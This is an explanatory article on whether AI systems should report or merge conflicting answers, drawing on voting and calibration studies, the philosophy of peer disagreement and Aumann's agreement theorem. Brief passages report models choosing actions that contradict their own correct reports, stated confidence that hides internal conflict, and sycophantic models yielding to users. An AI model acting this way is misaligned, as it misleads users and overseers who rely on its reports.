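# Should AI Systems Express Internal Disagreement or Converge on a Single View?

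## What it means for an AI system to disagree with itself

An AI system disagrees with itself when it reaches conflicting conclusions about the same question. A chatbot may give different years for the same treaty on two runs. In a system that uses seven models to check a computer program, four may approve the program and three may reject it. The system's designers can merge the conflicting conclusions into a single answer, or they can record the conflict and report it to users. This choice resembles older questions in philosophy, about how a thinker should respond when an intellectual equal disagrees, and in law, about whether a court should publish a dissent alongside its ruling.

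### Models, votes and probabilities

A language model is a neural network trained on large collections of text to predict what comes next, as Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models*. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one and adds it to the text. The software usually picks at random, weighted by those probabilities. This is called sampling, and it is the main reason the same question can get different answers on different runs.

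A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so every run should produce the same text, but in practice the texts vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which engineers gave an open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The texts differed because of server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers, which slightly changes the sums because of rounding. When the engineers kept the order of addition constant, all 1,000 texts were identical.

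An ensemble is several models, or several runs of one model, whose outputs a designer uses together. A panel is an ensemble whose members each give a verdict on the same question, and a majority vote returns the verdict that more than half of them gave. A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, written as a probability from 0 to 1. Calibration is how closely credences match how often the claims turn out to be true. If a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it gives a credence of 0.8 are true. The judge is the person or model that decides which answer to accept.

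### The four places where disagreement arises

Conflict can exist inside a single model before it produces any text, because the model gives several possible answers some probability at once. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied models that had stored inconsistent facts about the same subject. In all four models they tested, such conflicts often arose and ended in the final layers, the last stages of computation before output, so a user would see only one of the facts. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure this kind of conflict. It uses the model's internal activity to give two rival beliefs dominance scores between 0 and 1, φ₁ and φ₂, and calculates the conflict between them as φ₁ × φ₂ × (1 − |φ₁ − φ₂|). The result is high only when both beliefs are strong. Two beliefs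 at 1 give a conflict score of 1, while beliefs at 0.9 and 0.2 give only about 0.05.

Samples from one model can also disagree, but only when their conclusions conflict, not when they merely use different wording. In the Feynman experiment, the texts first diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so this was only a difference in wording. When conclusions do conflict, the usual remedy is to return the most common one, a method called self-consistency. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes the rationale that an uncertain model scatters its answers across samples, so agreement is evidence of correctness.

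Different models, often from different companies, can disagree as well. Microsoft sells a research tool whose Model Council mode sends one question to a GPT agent and a Claude agent, keeps both full reports, and adds a summary of where they agree and differ.

Finally, a designer can create disagreement by assigning models opposing roles, such as by telling one to defend a news story as genuine and another to attack it as fake. This disagreement is not evidence that the question is open, because the designer created it. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* that assigned positions can force a conflict on a task that doesn't need one.

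A survey of 141 studies of "debate" between models finds no widely accepted definition of the word, which covers at least two procedures. In group discussion, models see each other's answers and may revise their own, usually to reach a shared final answer. In adversarial debate, two models argue assigned or chosen sides before a judge, and neither has to change its position. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed adversarial debate in 2018 with a human as the judge. The hope, as *Elenchus* (2026) summarises it, is that argument makes the correct answer easier to recognise than to produce. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) describes the difference between the two procedures mathematically. Cooperative, truth-seeking messages add true evidence to what the judge already has. Adversarial debaters play a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain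 is the other's loss, and the relevant quantity becomes the judge's worst-case error.

### Seven models and one piece of code

Suppose a short function is meant to return the largest number in a list. It starts with a running maximum of zero and replaces it whenever it finds a bigger number. Seven models check the function. Four pass it, and three reject it because it would wrongly return zero for a list of negative numbers. The system could output at least four different things.

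The system could output only "correct". A person or another program could act on that verdict at once, and the system could be held to a definite claim. But readers could not tell a 4–3 vote from a 7–0 vote, and they would not see the objection, which in this case is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to trust AI outputs without enough scrutiny, and a bare verdict gives readers very little to scrutinise.

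The system could output "57% say correct", which keeps the margin but still drops the reason. Users may also misread 57% as the probability that the code is correct.

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) measured how often a 4–3 majority is right. Seven models from seven providers independently judged whether each of 600 pieces of code worked, and a full test suite established which ones did. On the 98 pieces where the vote split 4–3 in either direction, the majority was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 85.5% on the rest. With only 98 cases, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so this result alone can't rule out a true figure of 57%.

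A simple calculation shows why the vote share and the credence should differ. If seven members err independently, each is right with probability p, and the code is as likely to be right as wrong before anyone looks, then a given 4–3 pattern has probability p⁴(1−p)³ when the majority is right and p³(1−p)⁴ when it is wrong. The ratio is p to 1−p, so the majority is right with probability p, because three votes on each side cancel and leave one. If each member is right 80% of the time, a 4–3 split justifies a credence of 0.8 in the majority's verdict and a 6–1 split more than 0.99, although the vote shares are 57% and 86%. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so a lopsided vote is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

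The share of votes an answer receives can understate or overstate its chance of being correct. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, found that the share was generally too low across 39 sets of labels from human annotators. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the average gap between share and accuracy was 16.9 percentage points for the human crowd and 1.5 for a crowd of language models. When the votes are repeated samples from a single model, the share can be far too high. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, answering graduate-level science questions 50 times each. Where at least 80% of the samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. An 80% share might therefore justify a credence near one half or near one, and a designer can find out which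 only by checking past votes against outcomes.

A third possible output is the split with the reasons: four models found that the loop visits every element, and three found that a list of negative numbers returns zero. A programmer can check that objection in seconds. This format takes longer to read, and it helps only a reader who can judge the reasons. A patient with a medical question might see two fluent paragraphs and have no way to choose between them. Giving each argument a paragraph may also make a bad one look as respectable as a good one.

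The system could instead refer the matter to a person or a test. Here, one run on the list −3, −5 would expose the bug whichever side had the majority. But referral takes labour and leaves the user waiting for an answer, and many questions have no test. It also finds only some of the errors. Going by Shu's figures, sending every 4–3 split for checking would have meant 98 checks out of 600 and caught 34 of the panel's 107 wrong verdicts, while the other 73 had wider majorities.

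### What to track, what to act on, what to say

A system can answer "correct" and still make a referral, because the answer is a report and the referral is an action. A designer has to decide what the system should record about a conflict, what it should act on, and what it should tell the user. The record might hold all seven votes and the reasons for them. The system has to take a single action, since the code either goes into the product or doesn't. The report can include as much of the record as is useful to the user.

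Suppose a system has a credence of 0.65 that the code is correct, and shipping a bug is ten times as harmful as holding back good code. Shipping then has an expected harm of 0.35 × 10 = 3.5, and holding back has an expected harm of 0.65 × 1 = 0.65. The system should hold the code back, even though most of the panel passed it. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, it should ship. In either case, it can choose one action and still report the disagreement. For example, it could report that it held the code back although the panel passed it 4–3, and that the objection concerns lists of negative numbers.

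Experiments on single models suggest that a model's internal confidence signal, its rule for acting on that signal, and its verbal report of confidence are separate in practice too, so a designer could change one without changing the others. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) recorded the probability that models gave to their chosen answers on 1,000 factual questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. The models abstained roughly as if they compared their earlier confidence with a threshold. In one model, directly raising the internal confidence signal reduced abstentions, and lowering it increased them. The confidence that models stated in words also helped predict when they would abstain, although it was worse than the recorded probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

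The verbal report is often the least complete of the three. *Silent Arbitration* (2026) instructed models to adopt two incompatible personas. When asked directly whether the personas were compatible, the models raised the conflict in some form in 96% of responses and stated outright that the personas were incompatible in 33%. During an ordinary task, those figures were 50% and 7%. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared two ways of ranking a model's possible answers to factual questions, one using the model's internal activity and the other using only its outputs. Across three models, the internal method measured 40% more factual knowledge on average.

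A model's actions can reveal information that its reports leave out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, separately, for a clinical decision. The decisions carried information about the patient's true condition that the stated probabilities did not, though the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. A model can also act against its own correct report. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) includes three decisions in which a model correctly reported that a path was blocked and chose it anyway. These failures were hand-picked, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

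### The case for each side

The case for convergence starts with users' need for an answer they can act on. Someone who asks whether code is safe to ship has to decide whether to ship it, and a list of seven opinions leaves them to do the weighing they wanted done for them. Two people who ask the same question should also get the same answer, and much of the variation between runs comes from sampling or server load rather than from considered views worth preserving. A single answer makes it easier to hold a company accountable, while a product that reports that "some models disagreed" gives the company an excuse for every outcome. Merging answers also often works. Despite doubts about agreement as a measure of confidence, Ding treats it as well established that majority voting over samples raises accuracy.

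On the other side, a flat "correct" after a 4–3 vote expresses more confidence than the evidence supports, and once a system has discarded the dissent, nobody can check it. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, make this argument about the people who label training data. They argue that majority voting can discard the judgment of those who know most about a hateful phrase or a dialect, and they cite moderation models that wrongly mark posts in African American English as toxic. They grant that disagreement takes time and makes communication harder. Shu's experiment shows a similar loss among models. In the 291 cases that Shu could follow through three rounds of group discussion, the panel began with 24 wrong verdicts, 16 of them on split votes, and ended with 22, all unanimous. The original splits were a weak warning, since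 about 60% of the votes were split at the start and most of those verdicts were right. By the end only two votes were still split, and the majority was right in both, so a reviewer who checked the split votes would have found none of the 22 errors.

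## What a thinker should do when an equal disagrees

Almost no dissent remained after the group discussions in Shu's experiment. Whether the outvoted models should have given way is a version of a question philosophers ask about people: how should you respond when an epistemic peer, someone who knows as much as you do and reasons as well, reaches the opposite conclusion? Conciliationists think you should move towards your peer's opinion when you learn of the disagreement. On the steadfast view, you may sometimes keep your opinion unchanged.

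### The restaurant bill

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends who agree to split a restaurant bill equally and tip 20%. They can all see the total. One diner works out mentally that each person owes $43, while another gets $45. The two have done this many times. They usually agree, and when they have differed, each has been right equally often. Neither is unusually tired, neither has drunk more wine than the other, and both feel as sure as they usually do. Christensen concludes that the diners should treat $43 and $45 as about equally likely.

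The compromise is between credences, not answers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) points out, the diners should not settle on $44, which neither of them calculated. Treating both answers equally does not always mean giving each a credence of one half, because both may be wrong. The encyclopedia describes two students, Janice and Danny, who compare their mathematics homework. When their answers have differed, each has been right 40% of the time, and both have been wrong 20% of the time. Given that record, the next time they differ, Danny should give each answer a credence of 0.4 and leave 0.2 for the chance that both are wrong.

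Arithmetic problems have right answers that anyone can check, so the case might not carry over to harder questions. Christensen therefore adds a case in which two weather forecasters have the same data, training and past accuracy, but one puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. Forecasting takes judgment as well as calculation, but Christensen still thinks each forecaster should move toward the other's estimate.

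Christensen uses a medical case to test whether two equals can each keep their own opinion if the evidence permits more than one reasonable view. Two doctors have studied the same patient. One gives theory A a credence of 0.65 because it is simpler, and the other gives it 0.35 because the rival theory fits the data better. If A is true, the patient's best chance is an excruciating treatment. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for the first doctor to order that treatment while admitting that the evidence supports the colleague's figure equally well. The doctor should either find fault with the colleague's weighing of the evidence or move towards the colleague's opinion.

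### The equal weight view

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, turns such verdicts into a general rule. When you learn that an adviser disagrees with you, your new probability of being right should be

P(I am right) = P₀(I am right | we disagree, in circumstances C)

Here P₀ is the probability you would give if you set aside both your own reasoning about the disputed question and the adviser's answer to it. If P₀ is one half, the adviser is your peer. The rule also covers unequal advisers. Suppose you know that your friend, unlike you, can't think straight in hot weather, and you expect to be right in 80% of your hot-day disagreements. In any one of them, you should be 80% confident that you are right. So the equal weight view, despite its name, does not require you to average everyone's credences.

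Elga defends the rule by asking what would happen if you broke it. You and a friend judge a long series of horse races without learning the results. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right about 70 times, and you would be almost certain that you were the better judge, although you had only compared your answers with your friend's. Elga calls this absurd. It remains absurd even if you are the better judge, because the comparison gives you no evidence of that.

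Elga considers an apparent counterexample from Christensen in which, after a modest dinner, you calculate $28 and your friend calculates $280. Surely you needn't treat those answers as equally likely. Elga replies that your friend's answer strikes you as insane, and that this reaction is one of the circumstances of the disagreement. Before doing the sum, you would have expected to be right in most disagreements of that sort. But if your friend finds your answer equally insane, and each of you has had to concede about half of such disputes, the two answers are again equally likely.

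Elga thinks the rule also means that if 99 people whom you count as peers independently get the same answer to a sum, and you get a different one, your own calculation should count for almost nothing. Their independence matters because 99 people who copied one calculation would add little to it.

### Evidence about your own reliability

A peer's disagreement is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable your own judgment is. When diners split a bill, the prices on it are first-order evidence about each person's share. If another diner who is equally good at arithmetic gets a different result, that is higher-order evidence, because it makes it more likely that you made a mistake. Christensen called higher-order evidence "a weird, indirect sort of evidence" in an interview with the magazine 3:16.

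Chaturvedi and Kashyap, in *Conciliation without Command*, compare two cases. Gargi, an expert logician, is 0.9 confident that a conclusion follows from some premises. In the first case, an equally good logician, Maitreyi, has a credence of only 0.1. In the second, nobody disagrees, but Gargi learns of having swallowed a drug that makes logicians feel sure of themselves when they are right only half the time. In both cases Gargi should drop to 0.5. Chaturvedi and Kashyap conclude that Gargi should conciliate with Maitreyi because Maitreyi's opinion is evidence, like a second thermometer's reading, and not because Gargi owes Maitreyi anything as a partner in discussion. The opinion would matter just as much if Maitreyi had died after writing it down.

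A peer's opinion is also direct evidence for the answer the peer gives. Chaturvedi and Kashyap imagine a multiple-choice problem with the options 23, 25, 28 and 29. You choose 28 and your peer chooses 25. You should become less confident in 28 and consider 25 more likely than 23 or 29. Suppose each of you is right 70% of the time, your errors are independent, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options. Before hearing from your peer, you would give 28 a probability of 0.7 and each alternative 0.1. Afterwards, you would give 28 and 25 about 0.44 each, and 23 and 29 about 0.06 each. A system that recorded only that the panel disagreed would lose this information.

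If you could dismiss a peer by pointing to your own answer, none of this would have any effect. The independence principle is meant to prevent that by requiring that your reasons for discounting a peer's opinion not rely on the reasoning in dispute. You may discount your friend's $45 because they have drunk too much, or because you checked your sum and they didn't, but not because your own calculation gives $43.

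Critics argue that the principle protects opinions that nobody should take seriously. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, adapts a case from the philosopher Thomas Kelly. An editor named Rory mentions the Black Death to Max, a colleague who is normally just as reliable about history, and Max replies that it never happened. Rory would naturally reason that it did happen, so Max is wrong, but the principle seems to exclude that reasoning. Christensen answers that Rory has other grounds for doubting Max, because in a disagreement this extreme, a joke, a lost bet or a drug is more likely than an honest mistake. Justin proposes a narrower principle, under which you must set aside only the reasoning that the higher-order evidence calls into question.

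Another proposal is to let people stand firm whenever their initial belief was highly justified. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey supports this with the case of a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4. Christensen offers a counterexample in which your friend holds one ticket in a million-ticket lottery. You add up the numbers printed on it, compare the total with the winning number, and find no match. You are extremely confident that the ticket lost. Then your friend, who has done the same sum, shouts "I won!" Dismissing this would be a mistake, so high confidence can't be what justifies standing firm about 2 + 2.

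### Kelly and the original evidence

Defenders of the steadfast view argue that some evidence is private, since you can describe an experience or an intuition to a peer but can't hand it over. Critics usually reply that the peer has private evidence too. Defenders also argue that everyone ultimately has to rely on their own faculties, but the same argument would allow a novice to ignore an expert, which few philosophers accept.

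Kelly (2006), in *The epistemic significance of disagreement*, gave a different reason, known as the right-reasons view. Suppose two peers share evidence that supports a claim, but one believes the claim and the other rejects it. Their opinions carry equal weight, so they cancel out. The original evidence remains and still supports the claim. The peer who read the evidence correctly may therefore keep believing the claim, and the other should accept it.

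Kelly later gave up this argument. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly 2011) describes a mathematician who finds a correct proof of a famous conjecture and is practically certain of it. The mathematician shows it to colleagues one at a time, and each independently declares it unsound. Although they are all wrong, the mathematician would be unreasonable to remain practically certain. If the whole community's judgment matters, the first colleague's must have mattered a little, since otherwise the mathematician could have dismissed each judgment in turn. Adding equal and opposite opinions to the evidence also makes a larger part of the total favour suspending judgment, so the opinions don't simply cancel out.

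But Kelly also rejects the equal weight view, because under it the original evidence stops counting once the peers learn each other's credences. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some hypothesis. You read it correctly and arrive at 0.2, while I misread it and arrive at 0.8. On Kelly's reading of the equal weight view, we should both move to 0.5, and we would have to do the same if the evidence had supported 0.8 instead. In another example, the evidence supports 0.3, but both peers misread it, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They both move to 0.8, and Kelly doubts that averaging two mistaken credences can make 0.8 reasonable.

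Kelly instead defends the total evidence view, on which a reasonable opinion depends on both the original evidence and the peers' opinions. How much each counts varies by case. A proof is very strong evidence, so one doubting peer should lower its author's confidence only slightly. As more peers give their opinions, those opinions make up more of the total evidence, until they far outweigh the original evidence.

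Conciliationists reply that misleading evidence is still evidence. The two peers who converge on 0.8 each had a good record and then learned that someone else with a good record had reached a similar conclusion. Christensen distinguishes a reasonable response from a reasonable belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jack, who hears a bump in a house full of pets and irrationally concludes that there is an intruder. He searches upstairs, finds nobody and infers that the intruder is downstairs. The inference is a sensible response to the search, but his belief that an intruder is downstairs is still unreasonable.

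Peers need a rule about disagreement only when they can't tell which of them read the evidence correctly, and Elga's rule requires only facts that both can know. However, Kelly's example shows a real defect in any procedure that combines opinions without looking at the evidence again. Such a procedure could not bring the two peers from 0.8 down to 0.3. In the case of the seven models and the faulty function, the four that passed the code may not dismiss the other three on the grounds that the code works, but they may run it on a list of negative numbers, because the result would not depend on the disputed reasoning.

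### Whether conciliationism undermines itself

Many philosophers who disagree about conciliationism regard their opponents as peers, so it seems that conciliationists should lose confidence in their own view. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2007) thinks this objection defeats the unrestricted form of the view. *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem* retells his analogy, in which the magazine *Consumer Reports* recommends buying only toaster X but also following only the advice of another magazine, *Smart Shopper*, which recommends buying only toaster Y. Nobody can follow all of that advice. Similarly, a conciliationist who gives way to critics would have to hold both the belief that conciliationism recommends and the one that the critics' method recommends.

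Elga's solution is to conciliate on many matters but not on disagreement itself, because he thinks any fundamental method has to assume its own correctness. Some critics find this exception arbitrary. Other philosophers accept that conciliationism can give people reason to reject it, but deny that this makes it false, since a principle can be true even in circumstances where nobody can reasonably believe it. Christensen compares it with a principle that almost everyone accepts. If you think about a question for ten minutes, and then find that 1,000 better-informed people have studied it at length and unanimously reject your answer, you should stop believing your answer. This principle would also count against itself if enough experts rejected it. Weintraub (2023), in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, argues that many views of disagreement are vulnerable to some extent. Kelly's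 early position avoided the problem, though, because Kelly applied it to itself and did not treat the number of people who rejected it as a reason for doubt.

Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, renews the charge that conciliationism undermines itself. Justin defends the view conditionally, arguing that if higher-order evidence should change beliefs about the original question, which philosophers have not settled, then conciliationism probably follows. *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem* raises another problem, which remains even if conciliationism makes an exception for views about disagreement. Suppose Tom is 0.9 confident that Jimmy is his peer, and he gives ground when Jimmy disagrees with him about some question. Jimmy then says that he isn't Tom's intellectual equal and that Tom should ignore his opinions. If Jimmy's credence that he is a peer is 0.1, Tom's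 should now drop to 0.5, and so Tom loses his original reason for giving ground.

The self-undermining charge matters less to the designer of an AI system than to a philosopher. The designer can write a rule for combining models' verdicts on computer code without letting the models vote on the rule, much like Elga's exception. Jimmy's case is closer to practice, because a chatbot may give an answer and then warn that it makes mistakes. A warning attached to every answer shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how likely a particular answer is to be right. Warnings are useful evidence if the model gives them more often when it is wrong, which a designer can check.

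### Finding a peer

Two people are rarely exact peers, because many things affect how likely someone is to answer a question correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time, distraction and bias. More often, neither person knows who is better placed. The encyclopedia suggests treating such people as equals, since someone with no reason to favour either side can't justify favouring their own.

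Someone can be as reliable as you in general and still be less likely to be right when the two of you disagree. You may think Taylor is as good a judge as you are of whether the planet is warming, and still be 95% confident that if Taylor denied it, Taylor would be wrong. Elga counts someone as your equal only if you think you are both equally likely to be right when you disagree, which allows people to stand firm on many controversial questions. Suppose Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of politics who disagree about abortion. They have already discussed souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even if Ann sets aside the question of abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it. If she also sets aside all the related questions, too little of her outlook is left for her to estimate how reliable Beth is.

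This means the equal weight view doesn't require people to suspend judgment about almost everything. The drawback is that people end up deferring mainly to those who already share their outlook. Elga denies that this allows them to ignore opponents, since everyone should still listen to opposing arguments. But the rule works best where there is a record of who has been right, as with restaurant bills, weather forecasts and tests of code, and it helps least with moral and political disputes.

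### Believing one thing and arguing for another

How confident a person should be is a separate question from what they should say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the claim that disagreement should weaken a belief from claims about which views people should defend or investigate further. The diner who calculated $43 can think $45 is equally likely and still explain how to get $43. The mathematician can lose certainty in the proof and keep showing it to people.

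The best reason to go on arguing is that other people can't check an argument they haven't heard. If the mathematician deferred to the first few colleagues and withheld the proof, the community would lose a correct result without knowing it. First opinions also contain information that is lost when people revise them. Suppose both diners conciliate and report only that they are undecided between $43 and $45. A friend who comes back to the table can't tell whether they did the sum and disagreed or never did it at all. Elga also notes a free-rider problem. People are tempted to defer to the average opinion instead of thinking for themselves, but if everyone did so, there would be no independent opinions to average.

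There are also good reasons not to keep arguing for an answer you have come to doubt. Listeners usually assume that someone who argues for a claim believes it, and they may count that person as one more supporter. Some philosophers hold that you should assert only what you know. By that standard, a diner who thinks the two answers are equally likely should not assert that the shares are $43. Continued argument also takes time, and a skilled advocate can keep people considering a bad idea. The diner can avoid misleading anyone by stating the credence and the argument separately: "I think it's even odds, but here is how I got $43." The friends still have to decide how long to keep discussing it.

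### Groups that agree too early

A group can do badly even when each member responds sensibly to all the available evidence. Kevin Zollman showed this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using computer simulations of a model adapted from economics. Each agent repeatedly chooses between an option with a known success rate and one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Agents use whichever option they currently think is better. Those who try the uncertain option share their results with the agents they are connected to, and everyone updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. Using the known option produces no new evidence about the other.

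Sharing every result can lead a group to settle on the worse option. Suppose the known option works 50% of the time and the uncertain one works 60% of the time, but the agents know only that the uncertain one's rate is either 60% or 40%. Five agents each have a credence of 0.6 that it is the better option, so each tries it ten times. By bad luck they get 7, 5, 4, 3 and 5 successes, or 24 out of 50. If everyone sees all the results, every agent's credence falls to 0.4. The chance of 24 or fewer successes is only about 6%, but one such round makes them all switch to the known option, and because no more results arrive, the group never recovers.

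If the agents instead form a ring, in the same order, each sees only its own results and those of its two neighbours. The agent with 7 successes now sees 17 out of 30, and its confidence rises to about 0.88. Two others also stay above one half. These three keep testing, and the two who gave up can resume if their neighbours get better results. In Zollman's simulations, rings found the better option more often than fully connected groups did, but took longer. Zollman also found, in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), that strong initial opinions could have a similar effect, because stubborn agents keep testing too. Groups did worse when they combined stubbornness with sparse connections, because the disagreement lasted too long.

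Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor varied the model's settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) and found that sparse connections helped only when the problem was hard to learn, with few agents, small batches of results and two nearly equal options. In easier conditions, fully connected groups were about as accurate and reached the answer sooner.

Zollman's agents share results rather than opinions, and the group fails because it stops collecting evidence. A designer could therefore prevent the failure by reserving some tests for the option that currently looks worse, without limiting communication or asking any agent to hold a belief more firmly than the evidence allows. The model is most relevant to AI agents that choose which experiments to run or which leads to follow. It applies much less to a panel that rereads the same piece of code in every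 round, because the panel's beliefs don't affect how much evidence it has.

### Whether models can be peers

Bell (2026) points out in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that applying these ideas to AI is a problem because most philosophers define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which Bell presumes current AI systems lack. Bell suggests treating them as if they were human testifiers when this helps to answer a question, without claiming that they are. The problem matters little for peerhood, because Elga's rule requires only a probability of being right, and Chaturvedi and Kashyap's comparison with thermometers works for instruments that have no beliefs.

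Two runs of one model on the same prompt are closer to being exact peers than any two people could be. They have the same training, abilities and evidence, so before seeing the answers, nobody has reason to expect one run to be right more often than the other. The argument from self-trust has no force here either, because a run that gave its own answer extra weight would be favouring one random draw over another. A model rereading an answer from earlier in a conversation is more like the person in Elga's case who reconsiders a theory accepted years ago. The earlier answer deserves weight in proportion to how likely it was to be right in a disagreement of this kind. A model that has since run a test or found a definite mistake has good reason to prefer its new answer.

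A disagreement between two runs of a language model shows less than one between two people. Kelly asked why an actual peer's disagreement should matter when we can always imagine a peer who disagrees. Christensen answered that a possible disagreement shows only that you are fallible, whereas an actual one shows that somebody has made a mistake. With a language model, anyone can turn a possible disagreement into an actual one by sampling again. After 1,000 runs, one dissenting run means very little, and the share of runs that dissent is what matters. It is also a mistake to delete the dissenting runs and treat the rest as unanimous. Kelly similarly argued that a tyrant's belief is no better justified after he kills everyone who disagrees with him.

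Models from different makers differ in training, tools and typical errors, so a designer can't assume that they are peers. Their overall accuracy doesn't show how often each is right when they disagree. Suppose model A is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and model B on 80%. If B gets wrong everything that A gets wrong, A is right in every disagreement. If they never fail on the same question, A is right in two thirds of their disagreements, and if their errors are independent, in 69%. Elga's rule calls for the share of past disagreements in which A was right, counted separately for each kind of question. People rarely have such a record for one another, but it is easy to collect for models wherever the questions have known answers.

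A model and a person are less likely to be peers, because they usually have different evidence. A doctor has spoken to the patient, while a model may have learned from far more case reports than any doctor could read. The first step is to share what each side knows and see whether they still disagree. Bell notes that language models tend towards sycophancy, so even then a model's agreement may be weak evidence, and a model that gives way whenever a user objects has not given a second opinion. Track records can settle whose judgment deserves more weight on medical images or code, but nobody has an agreed list of past answers on abortion to score the model against. A user who judges the model's reliability on abortion by its views on related questions is in the same position as Ann with Beth.

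## The theorem that rational agents cannot agree to disagree

The peers in the philosophers' examples have the same evidence, but people and AI systems often disagree because each has seen something the other has not. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two ideal agents start with the same probabilities, and their present credences in a claim are common knowledge between them, those credences must be equal, even if they rest on entirely different evidence.

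### States, partitions and common knowledge

Aumann's model consists of a set of possible states of the world and a probability for each, called the prior. If both agents use the same prior, it is a common prior. Each agent's information is a partition, which divides the states into groups called cells. An agent learns which cell contains the true state and nothing else. The agent's credence in an event A is then

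q = p(A and cell) / p(cell)

In a card-game version of Aumann's four-state example, a dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, with equal probability. Alice learns whether the card is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. Bob learns only whether it is the 4. Each then estimates the probability that the card is either 1 or 4. Suppose it is the 1. Alice knows it is 1 or 2, so her credence is 1/2. Bob knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so his is 1/3.

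Alice knows that the card isn't the 4, so she knows that Bob's credence is 1/3. Bob knows that Alice's credence is 1/2, because it would be 1/2 whichever pair she saw. So they know each other's credences and still disagree.

The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires common knowledge, which means that both agents know something, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Bob thinks the card might be the 3. If it were, Alice would think it might be the 4, so she couldn't tell whether Bob's credence was 1/3 or 1. Bob therefore doesn't know that Alice knows his credence. An event is common knowledge only if it holds in every state reachable from the true one by alternating between what one agent considers possible and what the other does. Here all four cards are reachable, and Bob's credence isn't the same for all of them.

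### The proof

Let P be the set of all states that the chain can reach. P is made up of whole cells of Alice's partition, and also of whole cells of Bob's, because a chain that reaches one state in a cell can reach the rest of it.

If Alice's credence is common knowledge, it has the same value, q₁, in all of her cells within P. For each of those cells, p(A and cell) = q₁ × p(cell). Adding these equations together gives

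p(A and P) = q₁ × p(P)

The same steps for Bob give p(A and P) = q₂ × p(P). The left-hand sides are identical because the agents share a prior, so q₁ = q₂.

In the card game, P contains all four cards. Alice's credence is 1/2 throughout P. Bob's is 1/3 on three cards and 1 on the fourth, so its average is also 1/2 (3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1). With a common prior, the two agents' credences always have the same average over P. They can differ in a particular state only if at least one of them varies within P, which is impossible when both credences are common knowledge.

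### Reaching agreement by taking turns

Alice and Bob can reach agreement without showing each other any evidence. Alice announces "one half". Bob learns nothing from this, because she would have said it whatever the card was. Bob announces "one third", which makes it public that the card isn't the 4. Alice knew that already, so she says "one half" again. Bob now learns that the card isn't the 3, because if it were, Alice would be certain of it and would have said "zero". He moves to one half, and they agree.

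Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that two agents with a common prior and finitely many cells in their information partitions always reach the same credence by repeatedly announcing their credences to each other. Each announcement either rules out some states or changes nothing, and the agents can't go on ruling out states forever. Once neither can learn anything more from the other's announcements, their credences are common knowledge and Aumann's theorem applies. For any number n, there is a case in which both agents repeat the same conflicting credences for n − 1 steps and agree at the next. The credence they reach can also differ from the one they would reach by sharing all their evidence, although such cases are rare in this model.

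A credence alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start out thinking every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Each tosses it once, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their credences that the next toss will be heads are 2/3 and 1/3, and when they hear each other's numbers, both move to 1/2. If each had instead tossed the coin four times, one getting three heads and the other getting one, their credences would again be 2/3 and 1/3. But if neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, each may give more weight to their own. They will still agree eventually, but it may take several more rounds. Two AI agents could avoid those rounds by reporting the number of observations along with the credence.

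### How long the conversation takes

*The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) shows that the time needed to reach agreement does not explain why honest, rational people might disagree, although Aaronson had expected it to. Two agents with a common prior can come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. This bound does not depend on how much the agents know, and it still holds when each message is only two bits long.

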